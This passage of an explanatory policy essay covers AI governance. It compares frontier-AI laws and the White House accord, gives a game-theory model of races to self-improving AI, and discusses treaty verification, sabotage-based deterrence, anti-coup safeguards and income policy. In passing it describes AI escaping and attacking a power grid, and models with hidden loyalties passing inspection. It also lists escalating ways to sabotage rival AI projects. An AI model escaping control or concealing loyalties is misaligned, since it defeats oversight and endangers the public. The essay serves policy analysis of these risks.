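| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
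| Illinois law | Large developers of frontier models | Undergo independent audits | Signed, but audits begin in 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | All developers of such models, with extra duties normally starting above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

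The US president and the leading companies back the accord, but nobody can enforce it in court. The laws do bind developers, but California can fine a company only up to $1 million per violation, which matters little to one with revenue in the tens of billions. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

None of these measures sets a level of automation at which research must stop. They also cover some of the three risks better than others. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI that escaped and attacked a power grid could meet that definition, but the gradual replacement of officials and workers would not, however much influence people lost as a result.

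American states may also lose some of their authority. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Critics whom thezvi cites say it would also make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI system. A single national law could be easier to follow and enforce, but it could also protect people less than the state laws it replaced.

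### When both sides start although neither wants to

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer offers a simple model of why voluntary restraint may fail. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 only to the party that does it, but causes an expected damage of r to both.

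If r = 3/4 and two projects do twice as much damage as one, a party whose rival starts loses 1/2 by starting too and 3/4 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the party gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by holding back. Starting is better either way, so both start and each loses 1/2, although both would have preferred that neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and when risks add up in this way, it occurs whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both parties gain when both start. Above 1, starting harms even the party that does it, so neither has a reason to start.

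The result changes if a second project adds no danger, for example because self-improving AI either always destroys humanity or never does. With r = 3/2, a party that starts loses 1/2, whatever its rival does. A party that holds back loses nothing if its rival also holds back, but loses 3/2 if its rival starts. Each party therefore does best by doing what the other does, so it is stable for both to hold back and also for both to start.

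Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one is going to light them anyway, the other might as well enjoy them too. He suggests that people could end up in this absurd position through habit, because they started with tiny candles and carried on when only big ones were left.

He thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. The table adds a middle case, in which the second project does half as much extra damage as the first.

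| Expected damage r | Second project doubles the damage | Second project adds half | Second project adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 0.75 | Both start and lose | Both start and lose | Both start and gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Each copies the other | Each copies the other |
| 2.5 | Neither starts | Neither starts | Each copies the other |

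The remedy depends on which game the parties are in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r = 3/4, a promise to hold back is not enough by itself, because each party gains 1/4 by breaking it. An expected penalty above 1/4 would remove that incentive. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 1/2. In the flammable house with r = 3/2, reassurance could be enough, because a party does better by holding back as long as it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its rival will start.

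Real companies and governments also disagree about r, and any that think the risk is tiny will see no dilemma. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would be acceptable. Its suggestions ranged from repairing security flaws to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members had very different outcomes in mind. An agreement to wait "until it is safe" could fail if its parties disagreed in the same way about what "safe" means.

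### Checking an agreement

Countries that agreed to limit AI would need a way to detect violations. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

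Combining imperfect checks could work well. If each of the six had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, a violation would escape all of them less than 2% of the time. Escape would be much more likely if one problem defeated several checks at once, as a secret data centre with no monitored chips might. Many of the devices also don't exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attempt to cheat them.

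Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a rival's code inside the data centre and report only whether the project followed the rules. Both governments would first have to trust the inspecting AI, which may be nearly as hard as trusting each other.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement of this kind. After their presidents met in September 2026, the two countries announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. The channel could prevent an accident from looking like an attack, and talks could provide the reassurance needed in the flammable-house game. But the announcement did not limit what either country may build. Amodei wants to combine cooperation with export controls, which may be hard because China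 could see the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would keep a promise to halt AI development once systems gain certain abilities, because armed forces want those abilities. They also oppose a national project to win the race, because its data centres would be visible to satellites and open to attack. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power expects its rivals to disable any AI project that might let it dominate the world.

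The argument starts from what a rival would fear. If a country loses control of a superintelligent AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and could do so in increasingly drastic ways:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing, perhaps through a flaw in an employee's phone.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that training produces a disappointing system.
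3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces bomb the data centre or its power station.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that foresees this should decide not to try for domination. Building data centres underground would give little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this mutual vulnerability already exists, but that countries must maintain it. Countries should tell one another what would trigger each response, put large data centres far from cities, keep chips away from terrorists, and permit inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project.

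Deterrence of this kind depends on seeing the danger early, because sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, follows an obvious attack. Foreign governments can locate a data centre but can't easily see what happens inside it, so they could strike too late or because of a false alarm. Inspections would help, but the threat of sabotage might make a government hide its most advanced work.

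Another weakness of secret sabotage is that it can't deter a government that never notices it. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as useful cover, but it also means that a nervous government might blame an ordinary fault on a foreign attack.

The other main objection is the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, but it is part of the threat, and the country under attack might have nuclear weapons, so a measure intended to prevent world domination could start a nuclear war. Chan and colleagues urge countries to clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research, and to rehearse such a crisis in war games. That would reduce misunderstandings, but a country that had publicly committed to attack might find it hard to back down if the evidence turned out to be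 wrong.

### Safeguards against coups

Threatening another country's data centres does not protect against a small group seizing power at home. Governments and companies need internal safeguards against this before AI replaces many of the people who could refuse to take part.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to forbid using AI for coups, inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and prevent a few leaders from keeping the best AI to themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that legislatures and courts should get their own AI tools so that they can check a government that uses AI. Officials could publish the instructions that government systems follow, and citizens could have timely access to AI that can detect and challenge unlawful decisions. Governments could also require their AI systems to obey the law.

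An AI soldier that refused illegal orders would replace one protection that human soldiers provide. But a group that controlled the legislature could make its orders legal, and insiders might have access to a version of the model that refuses nothing. A system with a well-hidden loyalty could also pass inspection. It is therefore safer to use several models from different suppliers, and to require people from different institutions to approve changes to them, than to rely on one system's obedience to the law.

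These measures should be in place before an army or police force gives AI a large role, but most are still only recommendations. The White House accord's outside auditors and board committees could expose some abuses inside a company, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to stop a coup.

### Income, ownership and human officials

Companies and politicians have mostly discussed financial measures to address human replacement. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The proposals accompanied Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which also suggests long-term income support and tax credits for employers that keep their staff, according to ypyl's summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework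 Across Five Fronts* (2026). Governments would have to pass laws to implement any of these measures.

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If a worker's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year and the insurance covered half the loss, it would pay $10,000 a year. This would help during a gradual transition, but only if there are other jobs to take.

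A tax on computing could slow replacement by making AI more expensive. In the earlier example, computing that costs $2 an hour limits a person's wage to $2. A 50% tax would raise that limit to $3, but it would take a 900% tax to raise it to $20. The tax would therefore save few jobs once AI was very cheap, though it could raise money for people who had lost theirs. Its main drawbacks are that companies could move their data centres to countries without the tax, and that useful services such as medical research could cost more.

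Public ownership would give people a share of AI's profits without requiring them to work. The amounts could be small at first. If a US fund owned 5% of AI companies worth $10 trillion and earned 5% a year on its shares, it could pay each American about $74 a year. Paying everyone $12,000 a year would take a fund of roughly $80 trillion. A fund that bought shares early would benefit if AI companies grew enormously, but taxpayers would lose money if they didn't.

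A government could also guarantee everyone an income, funded by taxes. Paying each American $12,000 a year would cost about $4 trillion, or roughly 13% of the country's annual output. An economy transformed by AI might easily afford that, but people would then depend on the government's willingness to keep paying.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. The dividend was not secure even though Alaskans could still vote, work and sue. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a payment that politicians set every year.

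Rules that reserve some state functions for people would protect their bargaining power more directly. If soldiers, judges, tax officials and power-station engineers had to be human, a government would still need their cooperation. The American and Chinese presidents set a small precedent in 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and left almost every other function open to automation.

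Such rules have to preserve people's ability to make decisions as well as their job titles. Conitzer doubts that a judge who sees an AI system label a defendant "high-risk" will often overrule it, and expects a superhuman AI's arguments to be even harder to resist. Officials would need to practise working without AI and have the authority to reject its advice. This would be slower and more expensive, and armies would be especially reluctant to accept it if their enemies did not.

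If human labour lost its bargaining power, a government could withdraw an income guarantee or spend the proceeds of a computing tax on something else. It could seize a public fund or, with more difficulty, private shares. It could also repeal the rules on human officials, but it would still depend on the people those rules protected when it did so. Those rules are therefore the most likely of the four policies to survive, if governments adopt them before AI can replace the officials. They would protect people's influence but wouldn't pay an income to anyone outside government, so people would also need ownership or income support.

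### Where preparation is thinnest

Comprehensive human replacement is the risk with the least preparation. For self-improving AI, companies have thresholds for automated research, and some have already paused training. Governments' AI-specific preparations for a decisive strategic advantage are limited to early talks and untested plans, but nuclear powers also have submarines, secure communications and decades of practice at surviving an attack. No comparable system would keep governments dependent on their people if AI could do the work, and the main economic proposals would replace lost wages but not lost bargaining power. Governments probably have longer to prepare for this risk than for an acceleration of AI research, but current laws give them no way to know when that time is running out.
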